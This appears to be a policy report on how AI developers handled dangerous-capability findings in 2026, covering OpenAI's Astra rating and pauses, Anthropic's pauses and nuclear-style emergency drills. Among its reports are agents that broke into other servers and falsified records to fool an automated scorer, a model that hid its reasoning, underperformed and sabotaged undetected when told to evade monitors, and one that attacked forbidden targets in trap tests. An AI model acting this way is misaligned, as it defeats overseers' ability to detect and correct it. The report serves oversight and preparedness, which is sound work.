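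Axios reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, while Forlini wrote that it committed the company to pausing. In practice, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

OpenAI also acted as though safety work could continue during a halt, which the rule had left unclear. When it began moving Astra's paused work to more secure systems, it moved safety and alignment work first. This seems sensible, since stopping that work would have delayed the safeguards OpenAI needed.

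It is harder to tell whether OpenAI had "specified" a Critical standard. On August 7 it listed new controls, including isolated test environments, stronger protection for the weights and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. By August 18 it had defined stronger requirements and begun to apply them. But the framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI had still not updated it. Outsiders therefore had no published standard to compare the new controls with.

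A rehearsal in the spring could have started with this sort of finding, and staff would have had to decide whether "cannot rule out" counts as "reached".

### What stopped and what carried on

On August 18 OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads and its largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, partly to find out how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. Research elsewhere in the company and work on customer products also continued.

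OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It later explained that the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so the delay mostly affected those. It restarted the large frontier run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. The announcement does not list all the requirements or identify who judged that the company had met them.

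### How sure OpenAI was

On September 1, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra was Critical. The strongest evidence came from tests in which the model had to find and exploit unknown flaws without help.

OpenAI had first tried a published benchmark built on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but part of that score may have come from memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company then built a version using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered two previously unknown flaws.

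For the most demanding tests, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools. The model could use up to 64 subagents, or helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser and run code on the computer underneath. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release. That took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

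Tests by Irregular, the outside company involved in Anthropic's July incidents, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its successful attacks used new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

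One way to reach the Critical threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts had shown this for one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to judge how far those results would generalise, which the framework allows. It could have used Irregular's results to argue for a High rating and avoided the stricter duties during development. Its choice of Critical is some evidence that commercial pressure did not decide the rating.

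### The release of Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning and two days after announcing the firm rating. The framework does not forbid releasing a Critical model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The SAG made a recommendation based on an internal report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. This account of who decided is clearer than the one OpenAI gave in August.

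OpenAI released the model first to a limited group of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking help to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue.

The vetting matters a great deal. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks asking for working demonstrations of an attack under the standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, but a criminal who had stolen a defender's account could use them too. Unauthorised users had already quickly got into Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos Preview.

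OpenAI also had to guard against the model acting on its own. It designed traps from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the test that led to the July break-in, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but six days after the release OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Astra may also have sometimes recognised that it was being tested.

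Other results were less reassuring. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI stresses that this happened mostly when testers instructed the model to hide its behaviour. But OpenAI's 30-minute rule depends partly on those monitors, so this weakness matters for the next emergency as well as for the release.

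### British tests in December

Stronger outside evidence came on December 1, three months after the release, when the UK AI Security Institute (2026) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. The institute had hardened this one and had not planted any way in, yet Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both took over the network without help in every completed run. Both did original security research to get through. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so cost would not stop many attackers who obtained an unprotected version.

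The institute thinks the result supports the Critical rating of both models. It bears most directly on the framework's other route to Critical, devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. But the conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended.

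Even with those limits, the tests make OpenAI's cautious reading of its August results look right. Waiting for them would have left Astra unrated for four months. An exercise could put its players in the same position by giving them the internal results and Irregular's more doubtful ones, and saving the December results for the discussion afterwards.

### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic disclosed around September 1 that it had also paused some training. After finding its own intrusions in July, it stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks, and the riskier ones could presumably teach or allow the kind of behaviour seen in the intrusions.

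During the pause, Anthropic built a filter to watch for misbehaviour in these environments and modified it so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Most of this training had resumed by the time of the announcement. Some high-risk environments stayed off until staff had reviewed them by hand or improved the monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Reopening environments one at a time has an advantage over a fixed two-week pause because each stays shut until someone has dealt with its fault.

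Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the pause. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to set up real-time monitoring and make its test environments more secure. It also assigned some pretraining researchers to security work, while product teams stopped developing new features. The teams that moved had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual jobs.

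Two weeks earlier, on August 14, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Its own partial pause had probably begun by then. The two statements are compatible, because the earlier one was about the abilities of its models as a whole and the later one was about faulty or poorly monitored training environments. But a reader in August would probably have concluded that only OpenAI had stopped any training.

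### Anthropic and the automation of AI research

The next decision was about a trend. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is roughly a doubling of the normal rate of AI progress, and it applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it.

On November 5, METR (2026) published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data Anthropic had shared. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought help from AI probably explained most of the speedup.

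Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended filing to sell shares to the public that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on the overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Either basis is enough under the policy, so Anthropic's duties are the same. But the statement doesn't make clear whether Anthropic agrees with METR that much of the acceleration has already happened. METR's estimate alone seems close to the threshold, although progress could be faster on well-specified tasks than in AI research generally.

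Outsiders have little chance of settling this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic argued that publishing it could help other developers speed up their own research. That concern is reasonable for evidence about how to make AI research faster, but the redactions mean that the public must largely trust METR's reading.

METR also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. This is probably the long report that Anthropic cited when it said a pause was unnecessary. A pause might have been unnecessary even with a more accurate figure, but the executives who approve these reports need to know how fast their models are improving. If they first learned this from an outside evaluator in November, the ordinary escalation path did not work in August. They may instead have known in August, and the report may simply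 have described the trend too cautiously.

Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training, because in version 3.4 it promises a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors. Anthropic could therefore announce that AI was about to double the pace of its research and continue training as before.

OpenAI's measure gave a very different result for Astra, which did not reach even the High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the OpenAI system card. The model solved 78% of 41 real bugs from the company's own research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, but this was below the score OpenAI had chosen as a warning sign. OpenAI was rating what one model could do, while Anthropic was judging the pace of a whole company's research, so two developers in the same position could reach opposite conclusions without either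 misreading its evidence.

### A six-week delay before pretraining

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue.

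Amodei announced two other restrictions. Anthropic would not make new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse had improved, and as an experiment it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities. This wait gives testers more time to notice rare faults than the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview did, though other kinds of internal use could apparently begin sooner.

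The policy, including its rule for the research threshold, did not require any of this. Anthropic had declared that it had crossed that threshold 20 days before the delay, so the declaration may have influenced the decision. The delay was also relatively easy to carry out because the company was postponing a training run, not interrupting one. Nobody had to judge a half-trained model or explain an alarming result in a hurry.

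Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. The exact figure depends on the project's assumptions, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors have not promised to wait.

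The delay might achieve more than this estimate measures. Six weeks could be enough to close a gap in the security around the weights or to find a fault in a training environment, and either could prevent serious harm even if the model arrived only days later than it otherwise would have. Whether the delay prevents harm will depend on what staff finish by January, and outsiders would need to be able to check that work.

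### Were the pauses ad hoc?

Forlini reported that OpenAI presented its two-week pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes a popular commentator known as Roon, who wondered whether the pauses were a success for *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

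Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, was less impressed. He called the pauses a good first step, but told Nolan that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not just ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing. He said this in early September, but his criticism can also be applied to Anthropic's decisions in November.

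| Decision | What the written policy required | What leaders chose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July break-in | A review of the safeguards | A two-week pause in some reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI, after the August 7 finding on Astra | Extra safeguards during development; a halt if Astra had reached Critical and no Critical standard existed | A partial pause, with the largest run on hold until August 28 |
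| Anthropic, after its July findings | No pause in training | A pause of several weeks in higher-risk environments |
| Anthropic, after declaring the research threshold on November 10 | A delay only in two narrow situations | A delay of at least six weeks to the next pretraining run, announced on November 30 |

The Astra case is the best evidence that a written procedure worked. OpenAI had defined a dangerous level of hacking ability more than a year earlier. When tests suggested that Astra might have reached it, the company told the government and the public and restricted its own research, all within about a day of its decision. Without the threshold, staff would have had to persuade their leaders that the results were alarming at all. The policy was much less useful for deciding how much to stop and when to start again.

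Decisions elsewhere were less predictable. Someone who had read Anthropic's policy in July could not have foreseen any of its pauses, and would have had no grounds to complain if the company had not paused. That leaves much to the judgment of the people in charge. Amodei and Altman both accepted delays in 2026, but a successor might not, or might find it harder after a public share sale. Both companies were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar offerings, which gave them reason both to look careful and to hurry.

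The pauses are also hard to verify. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to pause and announced it themselves, and Anthropic did so only after most of the work had resumed. METR's researchers, who have had employee-level access at Anthropic since October, might be able to confirm that no large pretraining run begins before January. That would be an improvement, provided their access covers the relevant systems and they are free to publish what they find.

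Coordination across companies is the furthest from being in place. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries". Until such tools exist, a company's rivals may continue training after it stops. That was Anthropic's reason for removing its firmer promises in February.

A company can, however, make its own pauses less ad hoc without its competitors' agreement. Its policy could state that a finding it cannot rule out triggers the same first steps as a confirmed one, name the person who may restart training, and list the evidence that person must see. In August, OpenAI had to work out much of this after finding the problem.

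## Exercises that regulators require, and what AI laws require so far

American nuclear power plants have to write rules of this kind before they open, then practise following them while federal inspectors watch. Laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice call for AI developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents, but none of the three expressly requires a rehearsal.

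### Declaring an emergency at a nuclear plant

Operators at a nuclear plant work from a list of emergency action levels, which are the instrument readings and events that count as an emergency. High pressure in the containment building might be one. Each level puts the plant in one of four classes: an unusual event, an alert, a site area emergency or a general emergency. The company agrees on the first list with state and local authorities, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve it.

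The federal rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, gives operators 15 minutes to declare an emergency once their instruments show that the plant has passed an action level. They may not use that time to try to fix the problem and avoid declaring. They then have another 15 minutes to notify state and local governments. In the most urgent cases, the warning system should start reaching the public within about 15 minutes of that notification, and so within about 45 minutes of the first reading.

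The control room crew at a nuclear plant makes the first emergency declaration without having to persuade a chief executive. The crew has to act before anyone is harmed, since a plant can be in an emergency while all its radioactive material is still inside. A tester at an AI company who gets a worrying score on a biology test usually has neither a deadline nor the authority to declare anything.

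### An exercise every two years

Each site must exercise its emergency plan every two years. The company sends the scenario to the NRC at least 60 days beforehand. Between these exercises it holds smaller drills, in which instructors may help and staff have time to work out their own solutions.

The exercise involves much more than the control room. Engineers gather in a technical support centre, and another centre sends out repair teams. An emergency operations facility takes over overall management of the response, while a joint information centre deals with the press. State and local governments also take part. The NRC says its staff typically join four full-scale exercises a year.

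Over eight years, a plant's scenarios must include:

- an attack on the site;
- an event with no radioactive release, or one too small to require protecting the public;
- an emergency that starts in one of the two highest classes or quickly reaches it;
- the loss of a large part of the plant to fire or explosion;
- a response that depends on help from outside organisations.

The second scenario is included because people who have learned that every exercise ends in an evacuation may start recommending one out of habit, and the rule requires scenarios that guard against this. An AI developer could do the same by occasionally running an exercise in which an alarming test score turns out to be a software fault.

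### How inspectors score the exercise

NRC inspectors judge the plant's response and FEMA the response outside it, according to the NRC's *About Emergency Preparedness*. The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), in force since July 1, budgets 80 to 85 hours for inspecting each exercise. Inspectors focus on whether staff chose the right emergency class, notified the authorities, estimated radiation doses and recommended suitable protection for the public.

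A plant passes the 15-minute notification test if the authorities named in its plan have received at least the emergency class within that time. If a call fails because the company let its telephone list go out of date, inspectors treat the delay as a failure to comply. They judge whether the class was correct by what the players knew at the time, so information the organisers had not yet revealed doesn't count against a reasonable decision.

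The company must also criticise its own performance. Inspectors withhold their observations until senior managers have seen the company's conclusions, then compare the two. If the company has missed or misjudged a weakness that the inspectors saw, that may count against it separately. The exercise therefore tests how honestly the plant's operator reviews itself. Outsiders could not judge this at an AI company that kept its after-action report private.

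Inspectors also check whether organisers help players too much. A well-timed hint can hide a weakness, so prompting a player may itself break the rules.

The results count toward a running score. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2025) lists three measures of emergency preparedness: performance in drills and exercises, staff participation, and the readiness of facilities and equipment. The first is the share of classifications, notifications and recommendations that staff made correctly and on time. If that share falls below 90% over two years, the plant will probably be inspected more closely.

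### What follows a failure

The company must correct any weakness that a drill or exercise reveals. If the same weakness returns, inspectors examine the whole history of that weakness to see whether earlier corrections worked. The NRC warns inspectors not to treat a good performance by "one well-drilled team" as proof that the problem is solved.

If an exercise doesn't show that the plan would protect the public, or that staff have kept their skills, the plant must hold a remedial exercise. The NRC may also ask for one if the players knew too much about the scenario beforehand, for example because they had recently practised most of it.

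State and local governments face similar checks. Before FEMA approves a state's plan, the state must hold a joint exercise with the plant. eCFR's *Review and Approval of State and Local Radiological Emergency Plans and Preparedness* (1983) requires FEMA to brief the participants within 48 hours of the exercise and promptly put any deficiencies in writing. If the NRC finds serious faults in emergency preparedness and they remain after four months, it must decide whether to shut the reactor down.

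It is hard to tell how well all this would work in the worst case. *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, published by the industry association NEI, says that no American plant has declared a general emergency since the government set the criteria after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Most of the evidence about how a plant would respond to one therefore comes from exercises.

### Google's disaster tests

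Google has held a yearly disaster recovery test, known as DiRT, since 2006, although no regulator required it to start. Staff break parts of the company's real systems to see whether others can recover. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, described it in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012). The organisers sometimes barred leaders and experts from helping, to find out whether everyone else could manage.

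Some of the faults they found were ordinary. In an early drill, only one person followed the emergency communications plan to the right conference call. The next time, more than 100 people tried to join a line that could hold 40. On another call, somebody put the line on hold and everyone heard the hold music. During a simulated power cut at a data centre, staff who needed more generator fuel couldn't work out how to approve the spending, and someone offered to put a six-figure sum on a personal credit card.

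These drills cost money and can disrupt real services, so Google's organisers had to watch them closely and be ready to stop them. A frontier developer would need similar care if it practised cutting off a model that customers were using.

Google had a commercial reason to run live drills, because it loses money whenever its services fail. A developer that responds well to a dangerous capability may lose money because it delays a release, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Companies may therefore be less willing to practise pausing a release than restoring a service. Google also owns Google DeepMind, so at least one frontier developer has colleagues who know how to run a live drill.

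### What AI laws ask for

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain, it makes every large frontier developer publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The law recognises four kinds:

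- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

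A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and must describe in detail how they test for catastrophic risks and guard against them.

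The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's binding duties. A company that signs must make a first report by a deadline that depends on the harm: two days if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The report must include what the company has done or plans to do in response.

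| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | A safety incident, in terms close to California's after the amendments | Serious harm or a serious security breach involving the model |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the company must set out | How it identifies and responds to incidents | How it tests for catastrophic risks and guards against them | Who is responsible for managing risk; after an incident, what it has done about it |
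| Exercise expressly required | No | No | No |

The Code calls for companies to test their security by attacking it, but these attacks, like the red-teaming that replaced OpenAI's drills, don't test the companies' decision-makers.

SB 53 could still make an exercise compulsory indirectly. A company that breaks its own published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, so California could sue if the company promised a yearly drill in its framework and never held one. Anthropic's old promise to run exercises would have had some legal force in such a framework. But the penalty also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave the promise out.

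### Whether a discovery in training is reportable

Suppose a developer finds, partway through training, that a model is very good at helping novices make a biological weapon, but nobody has used it for that. In California this would probably not be a critical safety incident, because three of the four kinds require actual harm and the fourth requires the model to deceive its developer. The same is likely true in New York, if its amended definition follows California's as closely as it appears to. The EU's incident rules wouldn't apply either, because no serious harm or breach has occurred.

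In August, OpenAI found that the model Astra might have reached a Critical level of hacking ability. The company told the White House, though California's incident rule probably did not require it to tell anyone.

The July break-ins are harder to classify. The EU's five-day limit might well apply to agents that broke into another company's servers. Nobody was hurt, so under California's law the question would be whether the agents had deceived their developer. OpenAI's agents had falsified records to fool an automated scorer, though METR saw no sign that they meant to deceive people. Deciding whether that counts as deceiving the developer could take much longer than the 15 days the law allows for reporting.

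Governments may hear about a capability by slower routes. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A result that arrives just after one summary could go unreported for nearly three months. In the EU, a company must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a certain amount of training computation. Officials then know that a powerful model is coming, but they normally learn what it can do from a report due when the company puts it on the market.

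METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU Code, shows what a company might do internally in the meantime. The company would run quick tests each time the model's effective compute doubled, after each stage of post-training and before new teams gained access. A material change in the model's abilities would lead to a full risk assessment. This is a sensible way to find a dangerous capability, but it doesn't ensure that anyone outside the company hears about it.

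A nuclear plant, by contrast, must notify the regulator when its instruments show danger. An AI law could similarly require developers to report confidentially whenever they cannot rule out that a model has crossed one of their own thresholds. Developers might then set their thresholds higher or word them more vaguely, so the regulator would probably need to approve them, as the NRC approves a plant's action levels.

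### Outside observers inside the companies

Even without graded exercises, outsiders can learn something by watching how a company works. Six METR staff have had employee-like access at Anthropic since October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

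OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models scheme against their users, while Transluce and Goodfire study what happens inside models. All four work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

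The NRC also keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant. Their authority comes from the law, and the plant can't ask them to leave. METR's staff are in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited them, and neither they nor OpenAI's assessors can order a company to repeat a drill or correct a fault.

These embedded assessors could be most useful during an actual discovery. If they were present when a strange result came in, they could record when each person heard about it and what the leaders asked, details missing from the public accounts of Anthropic's earlier decisions. But they could say little about the escalation path if their scope were limited in the way OpenAI limited METR's Hugging Face investigation.

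The companies could also invite them to a drill and use the NRC's method. METR's staff would write down the faults they saw and keep the list sealed until Anthropic had finished its own after-action report. The differences between their list and the report would show how well the company examines itself, and METR could publish the number of faults each side found without describing any that might help an attacker.

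### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Engineers have studied the same types of reactor for decades, so they know roughly what happens when cooling fails and can choose a pressure reading that indicates a problem. AI developers have no measurement as dependable, and the next model may be dangerous in a way that nobody has thought to test for. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

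Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that AI emergencies don't fit neatly into categories. A cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biology laboratory, and a developer with separate procedures for cyber and biological dangers might not know which to use. Older industries also learned to coordinate over decades, partly from accidents. Mengesha argues that AI developers may not have that long, and that a severe accident would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn.

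These differences make it hard to grade a developer's judgement. An inspector can say that a plant chose the wrong emergency class, but METR and Anthropic have disagreed about how fast Anthropic's own research was speeding up, even though they had far more evidence than a drill would provide. A score for accuracy wouldn't mean much if the experts can't agree on the right answer.

Much of what nuclear inspectors check has little to do with reactors, though. They note whether the telephone list was current, how long the message took, and whether the deputy knew she was in charge. An inspector could check the same things at an AI company without knowing what its next model will be able to do. Plants also rehearse their response to attacks, even though nobody can fully predict what an attacker will do. Nuclear exercises therefore seem to be a fairly good model for testing the escalation path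 but a weak one for testing the capability threshold.

In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed letting every type of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, which gives a plant more freedom over its methods but still requires it to show that they work. A limited search found no final rule. Performance-based planning might suit AI developers better than a detailed checklist, because a checklist written for this year's models could soon be out of date.

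### Proposals for AI exercises

Researchers were calling for drills before any of these laws existed. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommended that the US government hold regular exercises, put resident inspectors inside AI companies and staff a hotline with people who could recognise an AI emergency. In one of their scenarios, set largely inside a developer, a new model speeds up AI research tenfold, and a few worried employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to contact. This would make a good exercise for both the developer and the government, which could test whether its staff respond to such a warning.

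Somani and colleagues put more of the duty on developers, recommending that they set clear escalation protocols and train regularly in using them. Both proposals leave details open, including who would grade the exercises and what would happen after a failure.

Mengesha describes the mechanism in more detail. A public authority would keep a library of emergency scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do if one occurred. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. For example, if Anthropic's plan relied on Amazon cutting off a model within an hour, and Amazon's plan allowed a day, the two companies could discover the mismatch before an emergency. The authority would update the library with lessons from drills and real incidents.

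To discourage empty promises, companies might put up money that they would lose if they didn't follow their plans. Good plans could earn lighter regulation or access to public computing power. Companies would then have a reason to write convincing plans, but those plans could still fail, so the authority would need to see some of them in use.

Mengesha also explains why companies might resist. The company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the burden, while everyone shares the benefit. Vague policies leave executives free to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors, and a precise trigger takes away some of that freedom. False alarms from a trigger set too low will wear down people's patience and create pressure to relax the rule, while a trigger set too high can let harm build up unnoticed.

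Some of these objections apply more to acting on a plan than to practising it, since a false alarm in an exercise needn't stop any real work. But a compulsory drill can become a show for the regulator. Nuclear companies know the date and write the scenario, which is partly why the NRC worries about leaked scenarios and hints to participants. A small AI regulator might struggle to notice such leaks or hints.

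Zhang and colleagues are more interested in prevention. They compare their recommended safety policies to building codes that prevent fires, and response measures to fire escapes. China already has official guidance on emergencies involving generative AI, which sets four levels of severity and asks companies to prepare. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to also require safety policies and tests for catastrophic risks. Better prevention would mean fewer emergencies, but a developer would still have to work out what to do when a test finds something the policy didn't anticipate.

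A legislature could start by requiring the part of the exercise that is easiest to grade. Once a year, an official would give a developer an invented test result without warning and time how long the result took to reach someone with the authority to stop a training run. The developer would then have to show that this person could find the right run and knew how to stop it. Grading the exercise would not require agreement on how dangerous the hypothetical model was, and the developer could continue its actual training run throughout.

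## A worked drill: a dangerous result partway through a training run

A company could time its response to an invented test result without waiting for a law. In the illustrative drill described here, the company, its staff, the scores, the times and the costs are invented, and only the policies and past incidents are real.

### Setting up the drill

The company is on day 15 of a 25-day reinforcement learning run. It plans to release the model in three weeks, after ten more days of training and eleven days of final tests. About 600 employees already use an earlier checkpoint, mainly for programming.

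The danger is that the model might help someone design new biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI already guard against models that help novices make known weapons, so a drill at that level would leave the players little to decide. Anthropic's next threshold is a model that could replace a kind of specialist of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its Critical threshold, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

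Under HSEEP, FEMA's exercise programme, planners first choose a few measurable objectives and then write a scenario that tests them. The organisers of this drill want to know how quickly a warning reaches someone who can act on it, whether the players agree on who that is, and whether staff can stop every copy of the run. A terrorist plot would make the scenario more exciting but wouldn't help answer these questions.

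The company plays its eight injects in real time over a long weekend. The organisers phone and page real people, and a small throwaway training run stands in for the real one. Every message begins with "this is an exercise", because someone might otherwise forward an invented leak to a lawyer or an investor. The company could instead play the injects around a table in an afternoon by adapting one of CISA's free tabletop packages, which include scenarios and discussion questions.

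The drill has eight players: the tester on duty, the head of testing, the head of safety, the chief executive, the research lead in charge of the run, the head of product, an on-call engineer and a board member. Each player is told only what they would hear in a real emergency. For the comparison with Anthropic's policy, the head of safety is also the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

The last two columns of the timetable show who may decide under each company's published rules. A dagger (†) marks someone with an obvious interest in continuing.

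| When | Inject | Decision it forces | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 16:30 | An automated test score jumps from 31% to 58%, above the alert score of 50% | Whom to tell, and whether to repeat the test first | Not stated | The SAG judges the result; no deadline for telling it |
| Friday 19:30 | The chief executive is on a flight until Saturday morning | Whether to pause the run tonight | RSO, probably | The chief executive's substitute†, or a leader with a veto |
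| Saturday 10:00 | A second test finds no jump | Whether a doubtful result counts as crossing the threshold | Chief executive† and RSO | SAG |
| Saturday 15:00 | An absent employee's account has asked the internal checkpoint about pathogens at 3 a.m. | Whether to cut off one user or all 600 | Not stated | Response teams; no named person |
| Saturday 17:00 | The stopped run has restarted itself | Who confirms that everything has stopped | Not stated | Not stated |
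| Sunday 12:00 | A rival launches a model that seems just as capable | Whether to keep the release date | Chief executive† and RSO, perhaps with the board and LTBT | Chief executive†, with the SAG's advice |
| Monday 09:00 | A journalist has the 58% score and wants a comment by noon | What to tell officials, staff and the public | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The research lead asks to restart the run | Who approves, and on what evidence | RSO, probably | Reviewing leaders†, each with a veto |

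### Friday: a strange score and an absent chief executive

The tester assumes that the scoring software is broken, as it has been twice that month. She repeats the test, which takes an hour and a half, and gets 57%. At 18:10 she messages the head of testing, who is at dinner and doesn't look at his phone until 18:55. He reaches the head of safety at 19:20, two hours and 50 minutes after the first score. Checking the result was reasonable, and neither company's policy requires her to report it first, but she could have done so and repeated the test while she waited for a reply.

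The organisers now ask each player to write down, without conferring, who has the authority to pause the run that night. Four name the chief executive, two the head of safety, one the research lead and one the board.

Under Anthropic's policy the best answer is probably the head of safety, who as RSO approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions" and makes judgement calls about what the policy means. But it is unclear whether she can withdraw approval for a run already under way, or whether she needs the agreement of the chief executive, who shares the final decision on risk reports. In this drill she waits until morning, as a cautious person easily might.

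OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive name a substitute, which helps only if he did so before boarding. OpenAI's guidelines of September 28 are more useful. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, they require senior leaders to review a safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues, and each of those leaders can veto the run. The reviewers include the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research. Even if the research executive wants the run to continue, any one of the others can stop it.

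The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all related runs immediately if staff find a problem that might invalidate the safety case. Their example is a new security flaw, so the players could argue about whether a surprising biology score counts. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect when it published them. They cover only reinforcement learning, so if the score had arrived during pretraining, the players would have had to rely on the older framework.

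### Saturday: contradictory evidence and a possible intruder

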